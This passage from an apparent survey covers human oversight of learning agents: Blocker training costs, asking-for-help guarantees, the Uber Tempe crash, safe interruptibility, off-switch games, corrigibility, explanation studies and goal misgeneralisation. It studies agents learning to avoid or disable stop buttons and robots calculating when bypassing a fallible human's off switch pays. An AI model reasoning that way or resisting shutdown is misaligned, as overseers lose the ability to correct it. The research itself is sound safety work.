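Here *C* is the total watching time, *t* is the time a person needs for each observation, ρ is the number of observations for each catastrophe the agent attempts, and *N* is the number of attempted catastrophes the Blocker needs as examples. In Pong, a person took 0.8 seconds per observation, the agent attempted a catastrophe once in 166 observations, and the Blocker needed 120 examples:

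0.8 × 166 × 120 = 15,936 seconds, or about 4.4 hours.

The total is small because the untrained agent kept trying to enter the forbidden zone. Once it had learned to avoid the zone, it attempted a catastrophe only about once in 100,000 observations. If the researchers had started with an agent that careful, the same 120 examples would have taken 9.6 million seconds, or about 110 days without a break. So the safer an agent is, the longer it takes to collect examples of what it must not do. Faster learners can make this worse, because they stop making mistakes sooner.

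Dangers that appear late also take a lot of human time to guard against. In Montezuma's Revenge, a game with many rooms and ledges, agents of the time might have needed 100 million frames to reach every room with a ledge they could fall from. Saunders and colleagues estimate that a person would need at least a year to watch all those frames.

They suggest several ways to reduce the labour. An agent could seek out catastrophes in a simulator, which lowers ρ. People could explain why an action is catastrophic, which might lower *N*. The person could also take a break while the agent is somewhere familiar and return when it reaches a new room. This last suggestion would save the most time in a hospital, where most corridors are uneventful, but a program would have to decide when to call the nurse. If it doesn't call her before a new kind of danger, and the Blocker doesn't recognise the danger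 either, nothing prevents the mistake.

### When asking is enough

Agents that request a takeover during training use various signs of trouble to decide when to ask, and some work well in tests. Whether any rule for asking can guarantee safety is a mathematical question. Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues (2025), in *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help*, begin with an agent that faces two actions it has never tried. One leads to high reward for ever and the other to low reward for ever, and the agent doesn't know which is which. If it tries the wrong one, it can't use what it learns, because it can't go back. It can avoid this risk by asking a single question of a mentor who knows the answer.

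But the mentor cannot answer everything. Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2024) prove in *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help* that if an agent asks for help on a share of decisions that shrinks towards zero, there are worlds in which it will almost certainly cause a catastrophe eventually, even though the mentor never would. In general, then, the agent must keep asking at a steady rate to avoid near-certain failure in the worst case.

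Their proof divides the possible situations into many sections, so that an answer in one section tells the agent nothing about the others. Suppose an agent makes a million decisions, spread evenly over 10,000 sections, and asks 1,000 questions. In at least 9,000 sections it never gets an answer and has to guess, and about 450,000 of its guesses will be wrong. The average risk of catastrophe from a wrong guess can be only 1 in 40,000, but with 450,000 wrong guesses the expected number of catastrophes is about 11, and the chance of avoiding them all is about 1 in 77,000.

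Both mistakes and questions can become rare under stronger assumptions:

- The mentor's way of choosing actions belongs to a known family that is simple enough to learn.
- What the mentor does in one situation is nearly as safe in a similar one, and any extra risk is at most proportional to the difference between them.
- The agent can measure how far its present situation is from those it has already asked about.

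The agent then predicts which action the mentor would choose and looks for the most similar earlier situation in which the mentor chose it. If that situation is close enough to the current one, the agent acts. Otherwise it asks the mentor and does what the mentor says. It also occasionally asks at random to improve its predictions. As the run gets longer, the total risk of catastrophe that the agent adds to the mentor's own approaches zero, and so does the share of decisions on which it asks.

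The second assumption is easy to break. Two corridors may look almost identical to a robot's camera except for a small "wet floor" sign. The assumption still holds if the software treats the sign as a large difference, but somebody has to make sure that it does. The third assumption amounts to assuming a perfect detector of unfamiliar situations, and Plaut and colleagues acknowledge that building one is a major open problem. The guarantee is also only relative to the mentor, so an agent with a careless mentor may be just as careless.

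### The price of the guarantee

The 2025 paper extends the result from avoiding catastrophe to earning reward, in a world where the agent can't undo its mistakes and never gets a fresh start. Over *T* steps, the total reward it loses compared with the mentor grows no faster than

T^((2n+1)/(2n+2)),

apart from constants and a logarithmic factor. Here *n* is the number of measurements that describe a situation, such as the robot's speed or the width of the corridor. If we divide by *T*, the bound on the average loss per step is T^(−1/(2n+2)), where the reward for each step lies between 0 and 1.

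| Measurements (n) | Exponent of the total | Bound on average loss after a million steps |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3/4 | about 3% |
| 10 | 21/22 | about 53% |

With ten measurements, reaching 3% would take 10³³ steps, because the agent has to ask about enough situations to have a similar one nearby wherever it goes. If it divides each measurement into ten ranges, one measurement gives ten kinds of situation and ten measurements give ten billion. The bound on the number of questions grows with the same exponent, so a robot with ten measurements might have to ask for help on about half of its first million decisions.

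These figures are upper limits for the worst case, and a real agent could do much better. Plaut and colleagues expect a set of examples collected beforehand to help considerably, but they say their algorithm is not ready for practical use. The theorem shows that an agent can in principle become both safe and self-sufficient, but a hospital couldn't use it to calculate how many nurses it needs.

### Leaving the exploring to a mentor

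Another approach makes fewer assumptions about the world but requires far more computation. Cohen, Catt and Hutter propose an agent called Mentee that leaves all exploration to a mentor. It keeps a list of possible explanations of how the world works, with a probability for each. The more it expects to learn from watching the mentor, the more likely it is to hand over control. In the long run it does at least as well as the mentor, and the probability that it hands over control falls to zero.

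Cohen and colleagues tested Mentee on a ten-by-ten grid in which about a fifth of the squares held traps that gave a reward of −30 for ever. The mentor knew where the traps were but otherwise moved at random. Mentee handed control to the mentor on about 7% of steps and earned more than the mentor, while agents that explored for themselves fell into the traps. Cohen and colleagues warn that only Mentee's exploration is safe, and that a wrong generalisation could still lead to disaster when it acts on what it has learned.

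*Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism* (Cohen and Hutter, 2020) addresses this weakness. Its agent considers its most probable explanations, adding them until they cover a chosen share of its belief, such as 95%. It then picks the plan with the best worst-case result among them. Suppose the hospital robot considers a new ramp and believes there is a 96% chance that the ramp is a safe shortcut, worth 0.9, and a 4% chance that the robot will tip over, worth 0. The usual corridor is worth 0.6 either way. On average the ramp is worth 0.86, so an ordinary agent takes it. A 95% pessimistic agent also takes it, because the first explanation already covers more than 95% of its belief. A 99% pessimistic agent must also consider tipping over, so it stays in the corridor. It may still ask the mentor, because it thinks the mentor might do much better, and if the mentor sends it safely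 over the ramp, it will consider tipping over less likely.

Cohen and Hutter prove that a sufficiently pessimistic agent will probably never cause a given kind of event unless its mentor has caused one first. The designers don't have to describe the event in advance, so the guarantee covers much more than a Blocker trained on 120 examples. But it holds only if the agent's list of explanations includes the true one, and in general no computer could carry out the calculation. It also covers only first occurrences, so if a hurried nurse acting as mentor once drives the robot through the ward while patients are sleeping, the theorem no longer rules out the robot doing it again.

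### A supervisor who looks away

Blocking requires a person who watches every action, and the proofs about asking assume a mentor who responds whenever the agent needs help. On the evening of 18 March 2018, a test car belonging to the ride-hailing company Uber killed a pedestrian in Tempe, Arizona, while the person supervising it was looking at a phone. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the US agency that investigates transport accidents, reconstructed the last seconds. According to the NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), the events were as follows:

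| Time before impact | Event |
|---|---|
| 5.6 seconds | The software detects the pedestrian, who is pushing a bicycle across the road, but classifies her as a vehicle |
| about 6 to 1 seconds | The operator looks down at the phone, which is streaming a television show |
| 1.2 seconds | The software determines that a collision is imminent |
| 0.02 seconds | The operator begins to steer away |

The software kept changing its classification of the pedestrian and discarded her earlier positions each time, so it never predicted her path correctly. Uber had also programmed it to delay hard braking for one second after it detected an emergency, partly to avoid false alarms and partly to let the operator take over. If full braking could no longer prevent the crash, the software wouldn't brake hard to reduce the impact. The design therefore depended on the operator in an emergency.

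An attentive operator would have had two to four seconds to respond, and the NTSB thinks that would probably have been enough to avoid the crash or reduce its force. The operator in the crash had completed the route 73 times in automated mode and spent nearly a third of the final trip looking down. On an earlier pass along the same stretch of road, the operator looked down for 26.5 seconds at once.

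Streaming a television show was a serious breach of the rules, and the NTSB names the operator's distraction as the probable cause of the crash. It also blames Uber for failing to prepare for automation complacency, a well-known problem in which people who supervise an automated system tend to stop watching it closely. The NTSB says of this kind of supervision that "humans are very poor at this task". Research on air traffic control, aviation and industrial monitoring has found the same problem, and people are worse at noticing failures when failures are rare.

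Uber's records suggest that this operator was not unusual in looking away. In less than a year, the company caught 18 operators breaking its phone rules, although it rarely checked its camera footage. Less than five months before the crash, Uber had cut its test crews from two people to one (Fortune, 2019). The NTSB found that this gave the remaining operator more to do and removed a safeguard.

Complacency makes the labour formula more worrying. If one observation in 100,000 is an attempted catastrophe and each observation takes 0.8 seconds, a supervisor would see one attempt about every 22 hours, or roughly every three shifts. People pay least attention under those conditions. Even a supervisor who caught 99% of attempts would have a 70% chance of missing at least one of the 120 needed to train the Blocker. Each miss is a catastrophe, and it also gives the Blocker an example of a catastrophic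 action labelled "safe".

After the crash, Uber put a second operator back in each car and began to monitor operators' attention as they drove. It also made changes that did not depend on anyone's attention, such as leaving on the Volvo's built-in emergency braking when testing resumed. Uber had previously switched this braking off during automated driving because the Volvo's radar and Uber's own could interfere with each other. In Volvo's simulations, the braking avoided the pedestrian in 17 of 20 variations of the accident and slowed the car to below 10 miles per hour in the other three. The simulations assumed perfect sensors, but they suggest that a simple automatic safeguard would have done more to protect the pedestrian than the human supervisor did.

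Unlike a car at 45 miles per hour, a delivery robot can usually stop and wait. Saunders and colleagues suggest that in some settings an agent could hold back any action that might lead somewhere new until a person has time to review it. A nurse could answer the robot's requests between patients and wouldn't have to watch it or react quickly. But the nurse might still become complacent. If 999 requests in 1,000 are harmless, the nurse may start to approve them without looking.

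## Will a learning system accept being corrected or switched off?

A supervisor can stop a robot only while it is within reach, and a learning robot may discover that it earns more reward by staying out of reach. Suppose a robot earns a reward of 10 for delivering medicine along the main corridor and 6 for using the slow back lift. On half the corridor trips, a cleaner presses the robot's stop button to protect a wet floor and carries the medicine the rest of the way. The robot earns nothing on those trips, so the corridor is worth 5 on average. The robot therefore switches to the lift, although the cleaner did not intend to teach it a new route.

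In *Safely Interruptible Agents*, Orseau and Armstrong (2016) give a similar example of a warehouse robot that learns to avoid working outside because people carry it indoors when it rains. They warn that an agent could also learn to disable the button used to interrupt it.

### Stopping a robot without teaching it anything

In their framework, an interruption temporarily replaces the agent's policy π with another one, π_INT, such as "stand still". The probability of action *a* in situation *s* becomes

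θ · I(s) · π_INT(a|s) + (1 − θ · I(s)) · π(a|s).

Here I(s) is 1 if the situation calls for an interruption, for instance because someone has pressed the button, and 0 if it doesn't. The probability that the interruption then takes effect is θ. An agent is safely interruptible if its own policy still approaches the one that would be best without further interruptions, no matter how often people have interrupted it.

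The definition lets θ start below 1 and rise towards 1, because a robot that always stopped at the same door would never learn what is behind it. Under one schedule that Orseau and Armstrong allow, θ is 1 − 1/√n after *n* visits to a situation, so the button would still fail one time in 100 after 10,000 visits. Designers can make failures rarer, but the robot then explores more slowly. A hospital would probably not accept an emergency stop designed to fail, even rarely.

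Whether an agent has the property depends on a detail of how it learns. Two standard algorithms, Q-learning and Sarsa, keep a table of action values. After an action brings reward *r* and leads to situation *s′*, each moves the old value part of the way towards a target:

- Q-learning: r + γ · (the highest Q(s′, a′) of any action a′)
- Sarsa: r + γ · Q(s′, a′), where a′ is the action the agent actually takes next

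Turning into the main corridor earns the robot nothing immediately and brings it to the wet floor, where going on is worth 10 and stopping is worth 0. Ignoring discounting, Q-learning's target is 10 even when the cleaner stops the robot, because it uses the value of the better action. The corridor's value therefore stays at 10, above the lift's. Sarsa uses the action actually taken, so its target is 0 on the half of trips when the cleaner stops the robot and 10 on the rest. The corridor's value falls to 5, and the robot takes the lift. Orseau and Armstrong's corrected version, Safe Sarsa, replaces the forced action with the one the robot's own policy would have chosen. Once the robot has learned to go on, the target is 10 again.

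The proofs for these algorithms assume a finite number of situations and an agent that keeps trying every action in each of them. Orseau and Armstrong leave open whether policy-search methods, which adjust the policy directly, are as easy to fix. These methods include COACH and the usual algorithms for training language models with reinforcement learning. When there are several agents, they may also learn from each other's interruptions, as El Mhamdi, Guerraoui and colleagues (2017) point out in *Dynamic Safe Interruptibility for Decentralized Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*. A second robot that gets stuck behind the first could learn to avoid the corridor even though nobody ever stopped it.

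Safe interruptibility preserves people's ability to stop the robot by preventing it from learning from the stops, so a robot that a nurse stops at the ward door will try again the next day. Methods that use takeovers as training data would learn from the nurse, but they would also learn from the cleaner, whose stops aren't meant as corrections. A single button can't be used both to stop the robot without teaching it and to correct its behavior unless the robot can determine why somebody pressed it.

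### A robot that is unsure what people want

*AGI Safety Literature Review* (2018) contrasts methods that make an agent indifferent to shutdown with methods that make it uncertain about its reward, so that it treats someone pressing the shutdown button as evidence about what people want.

The usual model for this is an assistance game, also called cooperative inverse reinforcement learning (CIRL). A person and a machine act in the same world and share a reward that only the person knows. Unlike in ordinary inverse reinforcement learning, the machine has to act while it is still learning, so it may ask, wait or try something harmless first, and the person can choose actions that are easy to interpret. Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues (2025) add in *AssistanceZero* that the machine gains nothing by fooling the person, because its reward depends on what the person wants, not on ratings.

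*The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) applies this idea to a single decision. A robot with a proposed action can act without consulting the person, switch itself off, or wait while the person decides whether to allow the action or press the off switch.

Suppose the hospital robot is evaluating a shortcut through the patients' day room. It estimates a 90% chance that the shortcut is worth 10 to the nurse and a 10% chance that it is worth −20. Being switched off is worth 0.

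- Acting at once is worth 0.9 × 10 − 0.1 × 20 = 7.
- Waiting for a nurse who never makes a mistake is worth 0.9 × 10 + 0.1 × 0 = 9.

Waiting is worth 2 more because the nurse blocks the shortcut exactly when it would do harm, so the robot has an incentive to keep the switch working. In general, the gain from waiting over the robot's next best choice is the smaller of two averages: the harm the nurse prevents (here 0.1 × 20 = 2) and the benefit the nurse allows (0.9 × 10 = 9). If the nurse makes no mistakes, the gain is above zero whenever the robot thinks the action could turn out either good or bad.

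Real nurses make mistakes. If the nurse gives the wrong answer with probability *e*, waiting is worth

0.9 × 10 × (1 − e) − 0.1 × 20 × e = 9 − 11e.

This is more than 7 only if *e* is below 2/11, or about 18%. If the nurse is less reliable than that, the robot does better by bypassing the switch.

Most of the loss comes from blocking good shortcuts, which accounts for 9e of the 11e, with the other 2e coming from allowing bad ones. If a nurse never allows a bad shortcut but refuses a quarter of the good ones, waiting is worth 6.75. Acting alone is worth 7, so the robot would bypass the nurse. If a nurse approves every request without looking, waiting is also worth 7, and even a tiny penalty for asking is enough to stop the robot from asking.

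### When the robot is sure

The robot tolerates fewer mistakes as it becomes more confident:

| Robot's confidence that the shortcut is good | Value of acting at once | Value of waiting for a faultless nurse | Error rate above which it stops waiting |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70% | 1 | 7 | 46% |
| 90% | 7 | 9 | 18% |
| 99% | 9.7 | 9.9 | 2% |
| 100% | 10 | 10 | 0% |

A robot that is certain what a person wants will let that person switch it off only if the person never errs. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues think a robot is sometimes right not to defer. For example, a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool alone should not let the child switch it off. But a robot would also not defer to a competent adult whom it wrongly considered unreliable. Designers can't solve this by making the robot as unsure as possible, because an under-confident robot does little useful work.

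*The Veto Variable* (2026) lists two conditions for deference: the machine's uncertainty must be well calibrated, and it must treat people's interventions as reasonably rational signals of what they want. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues themselves raise a third condition, that the machine has no better source of information. If the robot could find out exactly what the nurse wants by reading old complaints, it could disable the switch, read them and earn 9, whereas waiting for a nurse who errs 10% of the time is worth only 7.9.

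Critics call this the problem of fully updated deference. Astral Codex Ten's *CHAI, Assistance Games, And Fully-Updated Deference* (2022) describes it as a dispute between the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which raised the objection, and Stuart Russell's centre at Berkeley, which favours assistance games. People need an off switch mainly for machines that are confident and wrong. One possible reply to the objection is correct but does not cover those machines. It holds that a machine that has really learned what people want will do it, so stopping it would be a mistake.

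### When the robot starts with the wrong assumptions

Carey (2017) constructs such a case in *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework*. A machine chooses between a safe action, always worth 1, and a risky one that is equally likely to be worth 2 or −50. The person knows which value the risky action has. There is a 10% chance that a programmer has made a sign error that makes the machine believe the risky action is worth either 2 or 54. Both are more than 1, so the machine then takes the risky action regardless of what the person does. The error and the bad outcome coincide 5% of the time, which subtracts 2.5 from the average. Since no other outcome is worth more than 2, the average is negative whatever the person does.

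An off switch doesn't help if the machine decides whether to obey it, because the faulty machine has no reason to obey. If engineers hard-code obedience to the switch, the person can order the safe action and shut the machine down if it does something else. The average result is then 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 0 = 0.9.

This works until the machine finds a way around the place where the switch operates. Carey considers rewarding the machine for accepting shutdown. If the reward is large, the machine also shuts down when nothing is wrong. If it equals the reward the machine expected from continuing, small differences determine the result, and a machine that gains even slightly by avoiding the switch will avoid it. Carey concludes that shutdown should depend on a small, simple module that engineers can verify and that works even if everything else is faulty. The machine must also have no incentive to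 remove the module, and Carey doesn't provide a design that achieves this.

The blog post *CIRL Corrigibility is Fragile* replies that every method can fail if people implement it wrongly, though some are more fragile than others. (Researchers call a machine "corrigible" if it lets people correct it and switch it off.) But the post also finds that deference can fail if the game has several rounds, if the person is not fully rational, or if giving feedback takes time or effort. In the day-room example, if answering a request takes up nurse time worth 2.5, waiting is worth 6.5 and the robot doesn't ask.

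The post is more optimistic about the worst outcomes, and the arithmetic shows why. If the bad shortcut were worth −80 instead of −20, acting at once would be worth only 1, and the robot would ask even if each request reduced its reward by almost 8. So a robot that sometimes bypasses people on small matters might still defer to them on dangerous ones, provided it recognises the danger.

### When each side knows something the other doesn't

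A machine can have a good reason to bypass the off switch even if its assumptions are correct and the person never errs. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (Garber, Subramani and colleagues, 2024) describes an assistant that has code for deleting a user's files. Only the assistant knows whether the code suits the old or the new version of the operating system, and only the user knows which version the computer runs. All four combinations are equally likely, and not running the code is worth 0.

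| | Old code | New code |
|---|---|---|
| Old system | 3 | −5 |
| New system | −1 | 5 |

If the assistant always asks, a user with the old system should refuse, because the code is worth −1 on average on that system, and a user with the new system should accept. The average result is (−1 + 5) / 4 = 1. The assistant does better if it runs old code without asking and asks only about new code. The average is then (3 − 1 + 5) / 4 = 1.75. The user also benefits on average, but can no longer stop old code from running on a new system.

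Letting the assistant say which code it has would fix this. The user would then run only matching code, for an average of (3 + 5) / 4 = 2, and the assistant could always ask. But Garber and colleagues prove that two partial fixes, giving the person more information and allowing only limited messages, can each make the assistant defer less.

Asking also fails if the person doesn't understand what a request means. *A Contextual-Bandit Oversight Game with Two-Sided Informational Asymmetry* (Tong, 2026) describes a warehouse robot that has detected a broken shelf bracket. Taking an item from the shelf is worth 430 if the shelf is sound and −840 if it isn't. The operator can't see the bracket and thinks there is a 30% chance of a hazard, so the operator would value the action at 0.7 × 430 − 0.3 × 840 = 49 and approve it. In this model the robot can only ask or go ahead, and asking lowers the payoff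 by 100. Since the operator would approve anyway, the robot goes ahead without asking and the stack falls. If both sides understand that the robot asks only when it knows of a hazard, the robot asks and the operator stops it. That understanding would be hard to maintain if most of the robot's requests turned out to be harmless.

Machines that would each defer to a human when alone may not do so when they interact. Agrawal, Ebadian and Hammond study this problem in *The Multi-Agent Off-Switch Game*. If each of two machines expects the other to act without permission, waiting puts it at a disadvantage, and both may go ahead.

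### Putting deference first

*Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (Nayebi, 2025) makes deference a separate objective instead of deriving it from uncertainty. The framework ranks five objectives: deferring to people, keeping the switch accessible, telling the truth, limiting side effects, and doing the task. A lower objective counts only when the higher ones leave a choice, so no saving in delivery time could justify disabling the switch. Nayebi proves that this ranking produces deference in the off-switch game even when each side has private information. The framework removes the 18% threshold, but the designers still have to define "deferring" correctly, and a sign error in this top-ranked objective could be worse than one in the delivery reward.

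### The Oversight Game

*The Oversight Game* (Overman and Bayati, 2025) leaves the original agent unchanged and adds a layer that learns when to ask a person. At each step, the agent proposes an action and the layer chooses to "play" (go ahead) or "ask". At the same time, the person chooses to "trust" or "oversee". The person can correct the action or shut the system down only if the layer asks and the person oversees.

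The main theorem is that if the layer benefits from switching from "ask" to "play" in some situation, the switch can't harm the person. The first assumption is that when either side changes its own behaviour, its payoff changes by the same amount as a single function that both sides share. The second is that being asked does not in itself benefit the person. The simplest way to meet both conditions is to give the two sides the same reward, which makes the theorem almost trivial because whatever benefits one benefits the other. Writing a shared reward that reflects what the person cares about is harder.

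In a grid-world test, the agent and the person each lost 50 points for an unsafe action, 0.1 for each request and 0.1 for each act of oversight. Ignoring any detour, a request followed by oversight is therefore worthwhile if it has more than a 0.4% chance of preventing an unsafe action. The original agent's route ran through lava that was absent during its training. The person could intervene only by replacing a dangerous move with a random safe one, but the pair still learned to reach the goal without entering the lava. They made mistakes while learning, so a hospital would have to do this training in a simulator.

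For a more realistic test, Overman and Bayati turned 144 computer tasks, such as giving guests access to a smart lock, into small decision problems. They trained two copies of a 30-billion-parameter language model, one as the layer and one as the "human", and held back 30 tasks for testing. The layer learned to ask at 99.4% of risky steps and 3.9% of safe ones, and the simulated human oversaw 99.8% of risky steps and 2.7% of safe ones. This shows that two models can learn to coordinate when the designers have built the risks and penalties into the tasks. It is weak evidence about human control, because no person took part and the test did not include the effects of boredom or distraction.

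### An assistant that learns from one broken block

For a long time, assistance games could be solved only in toy examples with a handful of possible goals. Laidlaw and colleagues built one that has more than 10⁴⁰⁰ possible goals, set in the video game Minecraft. A person builds a house from a plan that the assistant can't see. Both gain 1 point for each correct placement or removal of a block and lose 1 point for each wrong one.

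A standard reinforcement-learning algorithm learned to do almost nothing, because its early guesses were usually wrong and lost points. AssistanceZero uses a neural network to predict which block belongs in each position and what the person will do next, and a separate search program uses these predictions to compare possible sequences of actions. AssistanceZero trained with a simulated person whose behavior combined planning and imitation of five real players.

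With that simulated person, the assistant built about 26% of each house and reduced the person's building actions from 245 to 179. An assistant trained to imitate an expert helper built only 3%. Real players rated AssistanceZero 3.1 out of 5 for helpfulness, compared with 1.7 for the imitator and 4.0 for a human expert. The players were impressed by how AssistanceZero responded to corrections. In one case, it had built the walls too high. When the player broke one block, it worked out the right height and removed the other extra blocks.

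One small correction changed many later actions, which is good evidence that uncertainty about the goal can make a system easy to direct. But the correction applied to one house, and the study didn't test whether it would carry over to the next. The result also depends on the shared reward. Laidlaw and colleagues tried rewarding the assistant only for its own blocks, and warn that this could be dangerous because the assistant might learn to keep the person from building.

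The assistant had no off switch. Most AI assistants in use today are language models trained by other methods. *ShutdownMod* (Biyani, Luyasu and colleagues, 2026) found that seven current language models usually stopped when told to, but none complied in every scenario.

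## Can people predict what a trained system will do?

A language model that usually stops when told to is safe to rely on only if people can predict when it won't stop. In studies that ask people to predict what an agent will do, accuracy varies widely from one situation to another, and people's confidence is a poor guide to how accurate they are.

### Forecasting a game-playing agent

Anderson, Dodge and colleagues (2019), in *Explaining Reinforcement Learning to Mere Mortals*, asked 124 people with no training in AI to predict what an agent would do in a simple strategy game. At each of 14 points the agent had to attack one of four areas, so a random guess would be right 25% of the time. After each prediction, participants saw what the agent did. One group got no explanation, and the others saw saliency maps, reward bars, or both. Saliency maps highlight the parts of the input that most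 affect the agent's estimates.

Reward bars split an action's value into the rewards and penalties that make it up. If the hospital robot loses 1 point per minute and 5 for entering the ward, the short route would have bars of −1 for time and −5 for the ward, and the detour would have −3 and 0. A nurse could see that the robot takes two extra minutes to avoid the larger penalty for entering the ward.

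People who saw both kinds of explanation described the agent's strategy significantly better than people who saw neither, but they were not consistently better at predicting what it would do. At three of the 14 points, the group without explanations did best and the group with both did worst, apparently because they had too much to take in. No group did better than chance when the agent made a counter-intuitive choice, such as attacking a distant fort instead of a tank that threatened its ally, which is when a supervisor most needs a forecast.

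The reward bars did expose a fault in the agent, which predicted heavy losses from hitting its own side even though it never seemed to do so when it had another option. It had learned with Sarsa, whose action values also reflect the random moves an agent makes while exploring. Only eight participants noticed the fault, and all of them had seen the bars.

### Choosing what to show

People can also learn about an agent by watching it, but most of what it does is uneventful. Amir and Amir (2018), in *HIGHLIGHTS*, select the moments when the choice of action matters most to the agent:

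importance of a situation = highest Q − lowest Q.

If the robot values the two routes at −3 and −6, the junction scores 3, the difference between them, while a choice between two identical lifts scores 0. Amir and Amir's program ran 50 simulated games of Ms. Pacman and kept five short clips around the most important moments. People were significantly more likely to pick the better-performing agent after watching these clips than after watching random or opening clips. A version that avoided similar clips worked even better.

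The importance score uses the agent's own values, so it can miss what matters to people. If two corridors take equally long and one passes a sleeping patient's door, a robot whose values don't account for patients' sleep gives the choice a score of 0. One solution is to let people choose which clips to see. *Interactive Explanations for Reinforcement-Learning Agents* (2025) tested such a tool with eight people, while five others watched highlights. All five felt they had no control over what they saw, and three rejected a correct hypothesis in favour of a vaguer one. The groups are too small to show which method is better.

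A summary that shows each robot's most likely route separately can also mislead, because the robots may act differently when they have to coordinate. In *Explaining Decentralized Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Policies* (2025), 20 people answered questions about coordination better with a summary of the joint behaviour.

### Better forecasts or just more confidence

In *A Comparative User Evaluation of XRL Explanations using Goal Identification*, Towers, Du and colleagues (2025) trained Ms. Pacman agents to pursue one of four goals: eating dots, hunting ghosts, surviving, or losing a life as fast as possible. A hundred people then tried to identify an agent's goal from an explanation of its behaviour, a task on which random guessing would be right 25% of the time.

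| Explanation | Correct answers | Correct when "very confident" |
|---|---|---|
| Video of a similar moment in training | 53.0% | 60.3% |
| Description and chart of expected rewards | 34.9% | 35.5% |
| The agent's next action in words | 28.7% | 20.8% |
| Saliency map | 22.5% | 24.4% |

People did better than guessing for every goal only when they watched the video. They rated the description of the next action almost as easy to understand, but it hardly helped them. A hospital that asked nurses which explanation they found clearest could therefore choose one that hardly helps them.

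Zhang, Guo and colleagues (2025) got better results in *Model-Agnostic Policy Explanations with Large Language Models*. They trained a decision tree to copy a simulated rescue agent, traced the tests that led to each action, and had a language model describe those tests in words. Among 29 participants, the odds of predicting the agent's next action correctly were four times as high with these explanations as with none. Someone who was right half the time without an explanation would be right 80% of the time with one. The odds were 14 times as high as with explanations that a language model wrote from samples of the agent's moves, yet participants showed no significant preference between the two kinds. They also couldn't tell which explanations contained false statements.

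A language model's explanations of its answers can make people more confident in predicting its behavior without making them much more accurate. In *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?*, Hong and Roth (2026) showed 28 people a question and GPT-4's answer, then asked them to predict its answer to a variation of the question. When participants also saw GPT-4's explanation, their average confidence rose from 3.21 to 4.38 out of 5, but their accuracy rose only from 61.4% to 63.4%, a difference of 14 correct answers out of 700 that could be due to chance. Explanations helped when they stated a rule that also applied to the new question, but some participants changed a correct prediction because of a persuasive detail that was irrelevant to it.

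Training models to explain themselves hasn't solved the problem of predicting what they will do. In *Would this change your answer?* (2026), other language models made the forecasts, and ordinary explanations didn't help them. Explanations from specially trained models helped weak forecasters but misled strong ones, because the explanations contained specific, confident claims that were often wrong.

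### What makes a system predictable

People can sometimes predict what a complex system will do without any explanation of how it works. In *People Can Accurately Predict Behavior of Complex Algorithms*, Popowski, Vasconcelos and colleagues (2026) showed 1,250 people a social media feed ranked by one of 25 algorithms. After some practice with feedback, participants predicted which of two new posts the algorithm would rank higher. They were right 85% of the time when the algorithm followed a single, familiar concept and applied it as a person would. When any of these three conditions failed, average accuracy was 54%, close to the 50% expected from guessing.

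Computational complexity mattered much less. People could predict an algorithm that used a language model to judge writing quality, but not one that simply counted first-person pronouns, because few of them thought to consider pronouns. A robot that avoids sleeping patients could therefore be predictable even if it runs on a huge neural network, as long as it recognises sleeping patients roughly as nurses do.

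People who have used coding agents (language models that write and run software) cannot necessarily predict which ones they will prefer. Kim, Wu and Kim (2026), in *SWE-WhatIf*, asked 16 users to forecast how they would rank three agents on a task from their own work. The users then read simulated replays without knowing which agent was which. Ten ended up with a different first choice, and 14 with a different ranking. Only two had forecast their final ranking correctly, while random guessing would have produced about three correct forecasts, since three agents can be ranked in six ways. Twelve users learned that a smaller, cheaper model was good enough. The study is small and the replays lasted at most three turns, but trying agents on one's own tasks seems a better guide than their reputation.

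People cannot rely on the agent's own forecast instead. *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?* (Barkan, Black and Sourbut, 2025) found that all the language models tested were overconfident about whether they would complete a task. Several became more overconfident as they worked through tasks with many steps.

### The right behaviour for the wrong reason

In the feed experiment, 8% of participants scored at least 80% with a theory that had little or nothing to do with the real rule. Posts with many likes also tend to have many views, so someone who thought views decided the order would usually predict it correctly. A learning agent can pick up a substitute rule in the same way.

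*Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco, Koch and colleagues, 2021) demonstrated this with CoinRun, a video game in which the agent starts at the left of a level and dodges enemies and obstacles to reach a coin. The only reward was 10 for reaching the coin, which was always at the right-hand end during training. When the researchers moved the coin, the agent still dodged the obstacles skilfully, but it generally ignored the coin and ran to the end. They use the term goal misgeneralisation for cases where an agent's skills carry over to a new situation but the intended goal does not.

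The reward was correct throughout, but "get the coin" and "run to the right" earned the same reward on every training level, much as several rewards can explain the same demonstrations. Running right was probably easier to learn, and nobody could have told the two goals apart by checking whether the agent succeeded in training.

Even when a test moves the coin, the score alone can be misleading. A standard agent in *CoinRun* (2023) still collected the coin on 59% of levels, but a baseline agent collected it on 56%. An agent that runs to the end often hits the coin by accident, so the 59% is weak evidence that the standard agent was seeking the coin.

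More varied training helps. When Langosco and colleagues placed the coin at random in just 2% of training levels, the agent went for it far more often. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) reproduced the original failure and found that varying the coin's position within the last fifth of the level was enough for the agent to cope with coins anywhere. A maze task needed more variation, as an agent trained to find cheese in the top right corner kept heading for the corner until the researchers spread the cheese over quite a large area. So designers can't assume that varying 2% of training levels will be enough for another task.

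Suppose nurses correct the hospital robot only at night, when the ward lights are off. It may learn to avoid dark wards rather than wards with sleeping patients. It would then behave correctly on every supervised night but drive through a brightly lit ward where patients were napping after lunch. The nurses could find the fault by testing the robot in a lit ward with sleeping patients and in a dark, empty one, but only if they realized that the lighting might matter.

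An explanation can reveal such a cue. In *Visualizing and Understanding Atari Agents* (2017), an agent learned to play Breakout by relying on "hint pixels" in the picture. After watching ordinary videos, 67.7% of respondents thought it mainly used the ball, but after watching videos with saliency maps, 67.7% correctly named the hint pixels. The maps worked here because the cue was a visible dot, whereas Towers and colleagues asked people to work out a long-term goal from the maps.

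### When a narrow lesson spreads

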